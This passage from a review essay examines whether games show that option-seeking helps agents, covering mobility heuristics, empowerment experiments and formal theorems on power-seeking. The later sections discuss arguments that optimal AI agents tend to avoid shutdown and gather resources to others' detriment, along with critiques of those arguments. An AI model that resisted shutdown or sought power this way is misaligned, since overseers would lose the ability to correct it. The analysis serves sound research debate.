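| How to choose the measure | Average win rate |
|---|---|
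| Always use mobility | 57.75% |
| Always use material | 62.09% |
| Use the model's choice | 71.03% |
| Use the best measure for each game | 78.71% |

Relying on mobility in every game does 21 percentage points worse than using the best measure for each game. That gap is more than twice mobility's advantage over using no measure. A player who knows only that a game is a board game has some reason to seek more moves, but one who has read the rules can usually do better. The model may have had an easier task than a player facing a wholly new game, because many of the games belong to the same families. For example, 88 involve sowing seeds around a ring of holes, as in mancala.

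The researchers released their data, so others could look for the games that favour mobility. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) labels Ludii's games with 428 concepts, such as whether a game has captures or checkmate and how many moves players typically have. With these labels, one could check whether mobility does best in games that end when a player cannot move, and whether it still helps in games won by connecting two sides of the board or reaching a certain square.

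This would also make the study more useful as evidence about instrumental convergence. The 695 games have many different winning conditions, but people invented most of the games to be interesting, and a game in which extra choices usually hurt the player might not have lasted. So even a measure that helped in all 695 would not necessarily help with goals chosen at random.

### Mobility as a training reward

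In these experiments, programs used mobility to choose moves, but only the result of the game counted. In *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, Quentin Cohen-Solal tried making mobility part of the goal. He trained programs by self-play with different rewards at the end of each game. The ordinary reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With cumulative mobility, the reward for a win was the winner's average number of available moves divided by the loser's, and the reward for a loss was the negative of that ratio. Every win still scored more than every loss, but a win scored higher when the winner had more moves available relative to the loser.

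Cohen-Solal trained each program for 48 hours and repeated the experiment 48 times. The programs then played each other, looking one ply ahead, and only wins and losses counted. The table gives their win rates against all programs trained on other rewards. The depth reward gives more credit for quick wins and slow losses. The table shows the simpler of its two versions.

| Game | Win or loss only | Cumulative mobility | Depth |
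|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 49.8% | 18.5% | 50.1% |
| Clobber | 43.7% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Amazons | 36.8% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Breakthrough | 39.0% | 43.9% | 69.5% |
| Santorini | 42.7% | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Surakarta | 33.5% | 55.6% | 43.1% |
| Lines of Action | 50.9% | 53.7% | 57.1% |

The paper reports averages of 45.4% for mobility and 40.3% for the ordinary reward. The second figure includes two more games, Hex and a version of Gomoku, where Cohen-Solal did not test mobility. In those games, the players take turns filling empty spaces, so they have almost the same number of moves. Over the seven games in the table, the ordinary reward averages 42.3%, which reduces mobility's advantage from five percentage points to three. The depth reward did better than either, averaging 55.2%.

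Mobility was the best reward only in Clobber, where every move captures a neighbouring piece and the last player able to move wins. Having moves left is very close to the goal of that game. Amazons also ends when a player cannot move, but a reward that counted the squares the winner's pieces could still reach at the end did much better there than cumulative mobility. Programs trained on it won 67.9% of their games. The player who can still move at the end of Amazons wins, but cumulative mobility is an average over the whole game, so it also rewards early moves that led to no advantage.

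The Othello result is the most surprising, because strong Othello players try to have more moves than their opponents. One possible reason for the failure is that the reward favored risky play. Suppose a program can choose between a certain win worth 1.2 and a risky line with a 60% chance of a win worth 3 and a 40% chance of a loss worth −1. The risky line is worth 1.4 on average, so the program would choose it and lose 40% of the time. The reward also depends on how many moves each player had earlier in the game, which the current position does not show, so the network could see identical positions lead to different rewards even with the same moves from then on.

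Rewarding the final difference in discs worked much better in Othello, with a win rate of 70.6%. A program trained this way can still learn to keep few discs and many available moves mid-game if that leads to more discs at the end.

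## Agents that seek options and are given no other goal

Cohen-Solal's mobility reward scored every win above every loss, so his programs always had an incentive to win. Other researchers have built agents whose only aim is to have options. Their experiments show how well a player can do when it seeks options instead of wins.

### Measuring influence over the future

Mobility in Othello helped to inspire the best-known measure of this kind. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for something that a bacterium near sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with savings have in common, and suggested that all of them have more options. They did not simply count actions, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Empowerment instead measures how much an agent's next *n* actions can influence what it senses afterwards:

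E = max I(A; S)

A is the sequence of *n* actions, and S is what the agent senses after the last one. The mutual information, I(A; S), is the number of bits of information S gives about A. The maximum is taken over all the ways of choosing the actions, so E measures what the agent could do rather than what it will do. An agent with two buttons that light different lamps has 1 bit of empowerment. If both buttons light the same lamp, or the lamps light at random, its empowerment is zero.

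When every action has a predictable result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in *n* actions. Suppose that an agent lives in these eleven cells, with walls all around, and can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right:

```
C . .
. O . . D
. . .
```

The table shows how many cells the agent can reach from the corner (C), the open square (O) and the dead end (D), and its empowerment at each, in bits.

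| Actions | Open square | Corner | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 | 3 cells, 1.58 | 2 cells, 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 cells, 3.32 | 6 cells, 2.58 | 3 cells, 1.58 |
| 3 | 11 cells, 3.46 | 8 cells, 3.00 | 6 cells, 2.58 |
| 5 | 11 cells, 3.46 | 11 cells, 3.46 | 11 cells, 3.46 |

An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest two-action score will walk from the dead end to the open square and stay there, because every other cell scores lower. If it looks five actions ahead, all the cells score the same, so it has no reason to leave the dead end.

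Objects can add options too. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, the same three researchers put a box on an unlimited grid. Without the box, an agent can reach 61 cells in five actions, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. Being near a box that it cannot move lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits, while being near one that it can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can reach about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. The researchers also proposed treating death as a state in which every action has the same effect, which gives a dead agent zero empowerment.

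### Sokoban without a goal

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2014), in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, removed the marked squares, so their agent had no goal. The agent looked for sequences of *n* actions that would leave it many possible outcomes over a further *m* actions. It kept only a few of these sequences, chosen to represent different strategies.

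In the first puzzle, a box blocked a doorway, and the agent planned four actions with a second horizon of three. In about 95% of the results, the box ended up beside or inside the doorway. The researchers think most people would also start by clearing the doorway if they expected a task but did not yet know what it was.

With a second horizon of five actions, the agent no longer cleared the doorway. In the most common set of results (92.7%), it stood next to the box without pushing it aside. From there it could reach 38 states, or 5.25 bits, because it could still push the box either way. Clearing the doorway at once would have left it with 31 reachable states, or 4.95 bits. The plans covered only four actions, so the experiment does not show how long the agent would have waited. But if it repeated the calculation from the same place, it might put off the push again.

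The second puzzle had three boxes, each in a small room where a wrong push would trap it for good. The agent chose four plans from 268 million possible sequences of 14 actions, only 13 of which recovered a box as fully as possible. Its plans included such a recovery of the first box in 81 of 100 runs, the third in 69 and the second in 43. The second box could not get through its doorway within 14 actions.

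Freeing a box lets the agent reach more states, so seeking options also serves the apparent task. In ordinary Sokoban the two can conflict. If a marked square is in a corner, the player has to push a box there to finish, and the box can then never move again. An agent that sought only options would have a reason to keep the box out of the corner.

### Escaping ghosts

Anthony and colleagues also tested a version of Pac-Man without pills or points. Three ghosts chased the agent through a maze, and each game ended when one caught it. The agent had a model of how the ghosts moved but no instruction to avoid them.

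With plain empowerment, the agent did not try to escape the ghosts, even when it planned up to four actions ahead. The measure counts the states an agent can reach, and states where a ghost has caught it count as much as any others. The second horizon fixed this, because a captured agent can do nothing more. Looking even one extra action ahead lengthened survival, and each additional action lengthened it further.

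The agent also learned to move back and forth between two cells until a ghost was directly behind it. A ghost in that position was completely predictable, which gave the agent more control over what happened next. The agent did this only when no other ghost was close enough to help surround it.

This preference for predictability distinguishes empowerment from mobility. In another test, an agent started on a wall between two rooms and could step down into either one, but could not climb back. At first, the empowerment agent chose the two rooms about equally often. The researchers then scrambled the directions in the eastern room in half of the runs, so that a move north, for example, took the agent south. After this change, the empowerment agent always went west. An agent that maximised its number of moves still entered the eastern room in about a quarter of runs, since it had just as many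 moves there.

### Narrow bridges and helpful companions

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) later tested empowerment in worlds resembling the video game Minecraft, where an agent can pick up blocks and place them elsewhere. They found that the agent rebuilt its surroundings as conditions changed. They regard empowerment as one of several motives an agent would need.

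The number of possible futures is a practical obstacle. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, put an agent on a small platform in a field of lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. Crossing would greatly increase its options, but there are about 62 billion sequences of ten actions, and few of them cross the bridge. With a budget of 10,000 simulated actions, an agent that sampled sequences at random headed for the bridge in 2 of 100 runs. A search that concentrated on actions leading to new states raised this to 52, with no change in the agent's aim.

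An agent can also protect someone else's options. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton designed a game companion that maximised the player's empowerment as well as its own. For example, it would shoot enemies that were trying to kill the player. The player supplies the goal, and the companion only has to keep the player able to pursue it.

### Causal entropic forces

The physicist Alex Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer made a much broader claim for option-seeking. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, simulated objects that random forces push around. For each position *x*, they considered all the paths an object might follow over a period τ, and measured the variety of those paths by their entropy, S. They then added a force

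F = T∇S(*x*, τ)

where ∇S points in the direction in which variety increases fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. They reported four results:

- A particle in a box moved to the centre, as far as possible from the walls.
- A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. From there the pole can easily swing to any other angle.
- A disc that was too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which released a third disc from inside.
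- Two discs in separate compartments pulled on a string together and brought an object within reach.

The last two simulations imitate tests of tool use and cooperation in animals. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that the same force might be the basis of a general model of adaptive behaviour. But in both simulations, solving the puzzle gave the discs another object to move, so neither shows whether the force would lead the discs to complete a task that leaves fewer possible futures.

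Wissner-Gross went further in interviews, calling the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence" in Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*. In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to control as many futures as possible, rather than the other way around.

He also told io9 that good chess and Go players try to preserve as much freedom of action as possible. Yet chess players often give up freedom to secure a win, for example by exchanging pieces when they are ahead. The 2013 paper credits the success of Go programs to maximising the number of accessible future states, but in the interview he described the best move as the one that preserves the greatest fraction of possible *wins*. Suppose one move leads to 1,000 possible games, including 400 wins, and another leads to 100, including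 70 wins. A player seeking options would choose the first move, but a Go program following the rule he described would choose the second, and applying that rule requires a definition of a win.

### The critics

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernie Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013) discusses their objections, one of which was that the physics was made up, since real particles do not behave as though they were looking ahead. Davis also told Ball that AI researchers want theories that explain or compute more than existing ones, and care little whether a theory is simple.

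Ball, a science writer, partly defended the paper. He replied that physicists often explore what would happen under invented laws, and he found the paper modest. But he came to share some of the critics' doubts after watching a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up. According to the video, the company's software could make money trading stocks. Ball asked whether it had done so or had only performed acceptably in a simple simulation.

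Other critics questioned the mathematics. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force is zero if time moves in steps and the random pushes are the same everywhere. For example, if a coin flip moves a particle left or right at each step, ten flips produce 1,024 equally likely paths from any starting point. Adding a slope that pulls the particle downhill changes where the paths go, but not how many there are. Kappen accepted that a force could appear in continuous time, but only with a further quantity the original paper did not specify. This objection does not apply to empowerment, which measures what an agent can bring about through its own actions rather than the variety that chance produces.

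### Having options and using them

An agent that applied empowerment literally to chess would avoid giving checkmate. Checkmate ends the game, so neither player can change the position afterwards and both players' empowerment falls to zero. The chess engine that counted only legal moves did not have this problem, because it also tried to leave its opponent with none. Ludii's mobility players avoided it because they could recognise a win within their two-ply search.

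Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a game's winning condition can conflict with empowerment, but argue that designers usually make players more powerful as they progress. Anthony and colleagues point out that Pac-Man is a survival game, so its rules already contain part of the task. They propose empowerment as a guide for players who don't yet know their goal. Empowerment can prepare an agent for many tasks, but their experiments never gave the agent a specific task to complete.

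Even during preparation, an agent can stop making progress. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent might get stuck on a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and always responds predictably. Useful work can also lower an agent's empowerment. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), a simulated robot gripper's empowerment rose as it grasped a block, fell while it carried the block through the air because it had to stay closed, and rose again when it put the block down.

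One alternative is to reward an agent for using a variety of options, not only for having them, though this still gives it no particular task. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes such an agent in a grid game with a predator and a small source of food. The agent developed complex ways of hiding and escaping, whereas a reward-driven agent mostly circled the arena clockwise.

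More recent experiments use Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-like game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight enemies. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared adults, children and trained agents, and found that people with higher empowerment tended to perform better. This is a correlation, and progress in the game may itself give players more options.

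*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) separates gathering options from using them. One part of the agent moves towards states with high empowerment, other parts carry out particular skills, and the agent learns when to switch between them. In Crafter, it learned to collect materials, build a crafting table and use it to make tools. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies without being rewarded for survival. Agents rewarded only for surviving learned to protect themselves but not to do the more complex crafting. A player who wanted a particular tool would still have to give the empowerment-seeking agent that goal.

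## How far evidence from games carries over to open-ended worlds

Each game has its own way of winning, but instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with different goals in the same world. An argument from games to that claim needs four steps:

1. Winning players tend to have more options than losing players.
2. This is true of many different games.
3. The wider world resembles those games in the ways that matter.
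4. Agents with many different goals would therefore tend to keep their options open in the wider world.

The evidence gives qualified support to the claims about games. Across the 695 games studied in *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*, trying to have more moves available helped programs on average, though not in every game. But in all 695 games, players take turns and see the whole position. Outside games, people and machines often act at the same time and know only part of the situation.

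Slater extended his discussion from chess to war in one speculative sentence of *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article, gives a chess example in which two very strong engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way. The example shows that skill makes players more alike, but both engines are trying to win at chess, so it leaves open whether players with different goals would also act alike.

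A contributor to the online discussion *Chess bots do not have goals* argues against generalising from chess to the wider world. The contributor says that many goals look like "trying to win" when the only possible actions are legal chess moves, but few of them would look like it anywhere else. Training would not favour those few, because "any neurons spent on considering real-world context" do not help choose a chess move. Another contributor replies that the worry is about general AI, which "will not be trained on a narrow domain". The reply is fair, but it means that chess programs provide little evidence about which goals a general system would have. They can still help show whether options are useful to an agent with a goal.

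### A theorem about arbitrary goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the closest formal result, which does not depend on games that people invented. Its agents move between a finite number of states. A reward function represents an agent's goal by giving each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

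Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left road leads to one place it can stay for good and the right road leads to a choice of three. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and the rewards of the four places are independent and come from the same distribution. Each place is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right three times in four. If the rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the place on the left is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of the three on the right is worth 3/4. The agent therefore usually goes right, even though it places no value on having a choice. Beal and Smith's chess program favoured mobility for the same reason.

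The rewards do not have to be random. Any four different rewards can go with the four places in 24 ways, and the highest is on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues define "most" goals in this way. They take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and compare how many of these favour each action. They proved that going right is optimal at least as often as going left if two conditions hold:

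- The futures available on the right include a copy of those on the left, after swapping some pairs of states.
- The agent can enter either region only by choosing left or right at the fork.

Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, but the requirement is easier to meet if the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future. The researchers then have to compare only the places where the agent could stay, or the loops it could repeat, and not the routes to them.

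One analysis of Pac-Man keeps the rules of movement but replaces the score with arbitrary rewards. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a living Pac-Man can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes, so for most reward functions it is best not to die immediately. The example varies the goal while keeping the world the same, which is not possible with records of ordinary games.

The original theorem showed only that at least half of the reassignments favour keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that the tendency grows with the number of alternatives. In a small environment with one dead end and three other places to stay, at least three-quarters of reassignments favour avoiding the dead end. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the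 best choice.

An optimal agent does not always move to the position with the most options. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one road leads to a junction with access to three final places, while a shortcut leads to only two of them. They measure power roughly as the average value of the best outcome an agent can reach, which is 3/4 at the junction and 2/3 on the shortcut if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. But two times in three, the best place is one of the two on the shortcut, and an agent that knows this does better to take the shortcut because it doesn't need access to the third.

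### One goal in each game

The 695 games differ in their boards and pieces as well as their goals, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of changing the goal. Comparing chess with losing chess comes closer to isolating it, because the two games share a board and almost all their piece movements. Opening lines early is good in chess but can be disastrous in losing chess, so changing the goal can make freedom of movement a disadvantage.

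Defenders of convergence can reply that their claim only requires most goals to favour having more options. If chess players were given secret tasks, such as bringing a knight to a particular corner or getting a pawn to the far side of the board, a player with more pieces and open lines could probably carry out most of them more easily. But this depends on which tasks are chosen. A player told to keep every pawn on its starting square, for example, would have little use for open lines.

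Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the convergence argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. In a game, a move can promote the goal by raising the chance of winning. That standard is harder to apply to an agent that wants, for example, to behave honestly.

Different goals can also call for different kinds of freedom. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to the possible outcomes. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent must choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the average value of each ability to two kinds of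 agent.

| Ability | Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Make one outcome more likely | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney used a general version of this example to prove that no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. Similarly, at the end of a chess match, a player who needs only a draw wants to rule out a loss, while the opponent needs a better chance of winning.

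If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money might, nearly every such agent will choose it. But Tarsney accepts that real choices are rarely so simple, because almost every action rules something out.

People may have kept playing mainly the games that reward having more options, which would bias the evidence. But a game that the player with more moves always won would soon become boring, so people may also have favoured games in which other advantages can outweigh mobility. Researchers could measure the bias by repeating the mobility test on randomly generated games, such as those from Pell's generator. The theorem avoids this bias because it covers every environment that meets its conditions, but it does not show how common such environments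 are.

### Opponents and other people

Part of the value of mobility in games comes from restricting the opponent, as Karpov did to Unzicker, and that part does not carry over to an agent with no opponent. People outside games often want compatible things. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that the group would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the order without taking it from anyone else. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also points out that other agents tend to force more decisions, so a future without people might offer an AI fewer choices. Thorstad cites Gallow's work in arguing that an agent can want to preserve its options without wanting to disempower humanity.

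The best reply is that goals often conflict. If two agents want incompatible outcomes and neither will yield, one can be sure of succeeding only if the other cannot stop it. Competition for limited energy or land would give an agent a similar reason to restrict its rivals. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They did not prove this, and they acknowledged that nobody yet understood formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

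Games are better evidence about conflicts than about the value of an agent's own options, and only some situations outside games are conflicts.

### How many options are there?

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in each position. Outside games, a person who crosses a room has taken one action or thousands, depending on how finely an observer divides the movement. Even game programmers disagree about whether to count unsafe moves, and whether to count two moves to the same square as one or two.

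Thorstad turns this into an objection to the theorem. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can move between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

Suppose the single place on the left of the fork becomes nine, which differ only in how many sheep the agent counts. If all twelve places have independent rewards, the best is now on the left three times in four. If the agent does not care about the number of sheep, the nine places still count as one, and the best place is on the right three times in four, as before.

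Thorstad argues that such cases pose a dilemma. If agents would choose Dreamland, designers could make them harmless by telling them about it. If agents would instead reject it because its states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict their behaviour, and a count that favours avoiding shutdown is weak evidence that agents would avoid it.

A defender could count only differences that matter to many goals. Far more goals depend on who controls a power station than on the number of imaginary sheep. That seems reasonable, but it assumes something about which goals are likely, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to hold without such an assumption.

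An agent may also have options that it is unlikely to find. Turner and colleagues note that some course of action would lead a reader to pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. In one of their examples, one branch leads to two outcomes, each reached by half the available actions. The other branch leads to three outcomes, but an agent can reach two of them only by finding one particular action for each among an astronomical number. An optimal agent usually has more power on the branch with three outcomes, but an agent that learns by trial and error will probably find only one outcome there, and does better on the other branch. Much as a chess player gains little from 35 legal moves if 34 are bad, a learning agent gains little from outcomes it can't find, so a measure of options for real agents has to allow for what they can find.

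### Longer horizons and greater uncertainty

Other differences between games and the world strengthen the case for keeping options open. A chess player's options, for example, lose their value when the game ends, but the world outside games has no set end point, so an agent with long-term goals may be able to use an option for years.

Turner and colleagues' work shows why the horizon matters. Suppose each road at the fork begins with a single stretch, and the rewards on the two stretches come from the same distribution. An agent that cares only about the reward on that first stretch is equally likely to go either way, whereas one that cares about its final destination goes right three times in four.

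Gallow gives an example with more steps, in which an agent knows which prize will be available each day and can take that day's prize or wait. The game ends when it takes a prize. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires are random, the first prize is its favourite one time in ten, so it waits on the first day nine times in ten. With 100 prizes, it waits 99 times in 100. Gallow concludes that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that allow more choices later.

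But not every agent in an open-ended world has a long-term goal. Gallow also imagines an agent whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire resources it did not need would delay the delivery.

Uncertainty is the other main reason options may matter more outside games. In ordinary life, unlike in chess, waiting can reveal hidden facts. Suppose one of two investments will pay 1 and the other nothing, and an investor will find out tomorrow which is which. Choosing today is worth 1/2 on average, and waiting is worth 1. If the investor would learn nothing by tomorrow, waiting would be worth only 1/2. Tarsney points out that free information never reduces what an agent can achieve, because the agent can always ignore it. This point is closely related to a result named after I. J. Good, who commented on Slater's paper.

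Gallow also found that agents with random desires are somewhat biased towards actions that leave less to chance. An action that might lead to any of a hundred outcomes has a value close to their average, so it is unlikely to be the best choice. Actions that lead to more choices tend to be less predictable, so this bias works against them. In an online discussion of one such case, Gallow had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

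A bias towards more choices can also lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Over ten rounds there are eleven plans, since the agent can take the safe option in any round or never take it. Ten of these plans begin with roulette, so an agent equally likely to follow any of them has a ten-in-eleven chance of risking its life at least once. Gallow found a bias towards preserving current desires, but not towards acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities or staying alive in general.

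### Would agents actually seek options?

Turner and colleagues proved their theorem for optimal policies in finite environments and illustrated it mainly with simple cases. They expected the main conclusions to apply more widely, but cautioned that trained systems are rarely optimal and often observe only part of their environment.

Thorstad also objects that counting goals does not show how likely they are. He values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a goal that favours robbery, but this does not mean he could easily have had that goal. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of reassignments that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI system's training may make some goals far more likely than others.

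Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They accepted that designers would try to give agents good goals, but thought it might be hard to specify goals that did not reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn human values well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. Game results cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what training produces.

Turner later became much more critical of how the result had been presented. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post about the result, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He thought the post gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do. The theorem treats reward as the agent's goal, but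 in practice rewards adjust a network during training, and the trained network need not pursue reward at all. Turner and Tadepalli's later work moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically.

Tarsney still sees some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, especially for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. The ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would help with almost any goal, so it matters less that other kinds of power are hard to compare. The agent might still not seek such power if it already expected a very good outcome or if the downsides of seeking it were too great. In a world with many powerful agents, no agent could expect such control, and seeking power could be dangerous and rule out a quiet private life. We could then predict much less about what agents do from the fact that power is useful.
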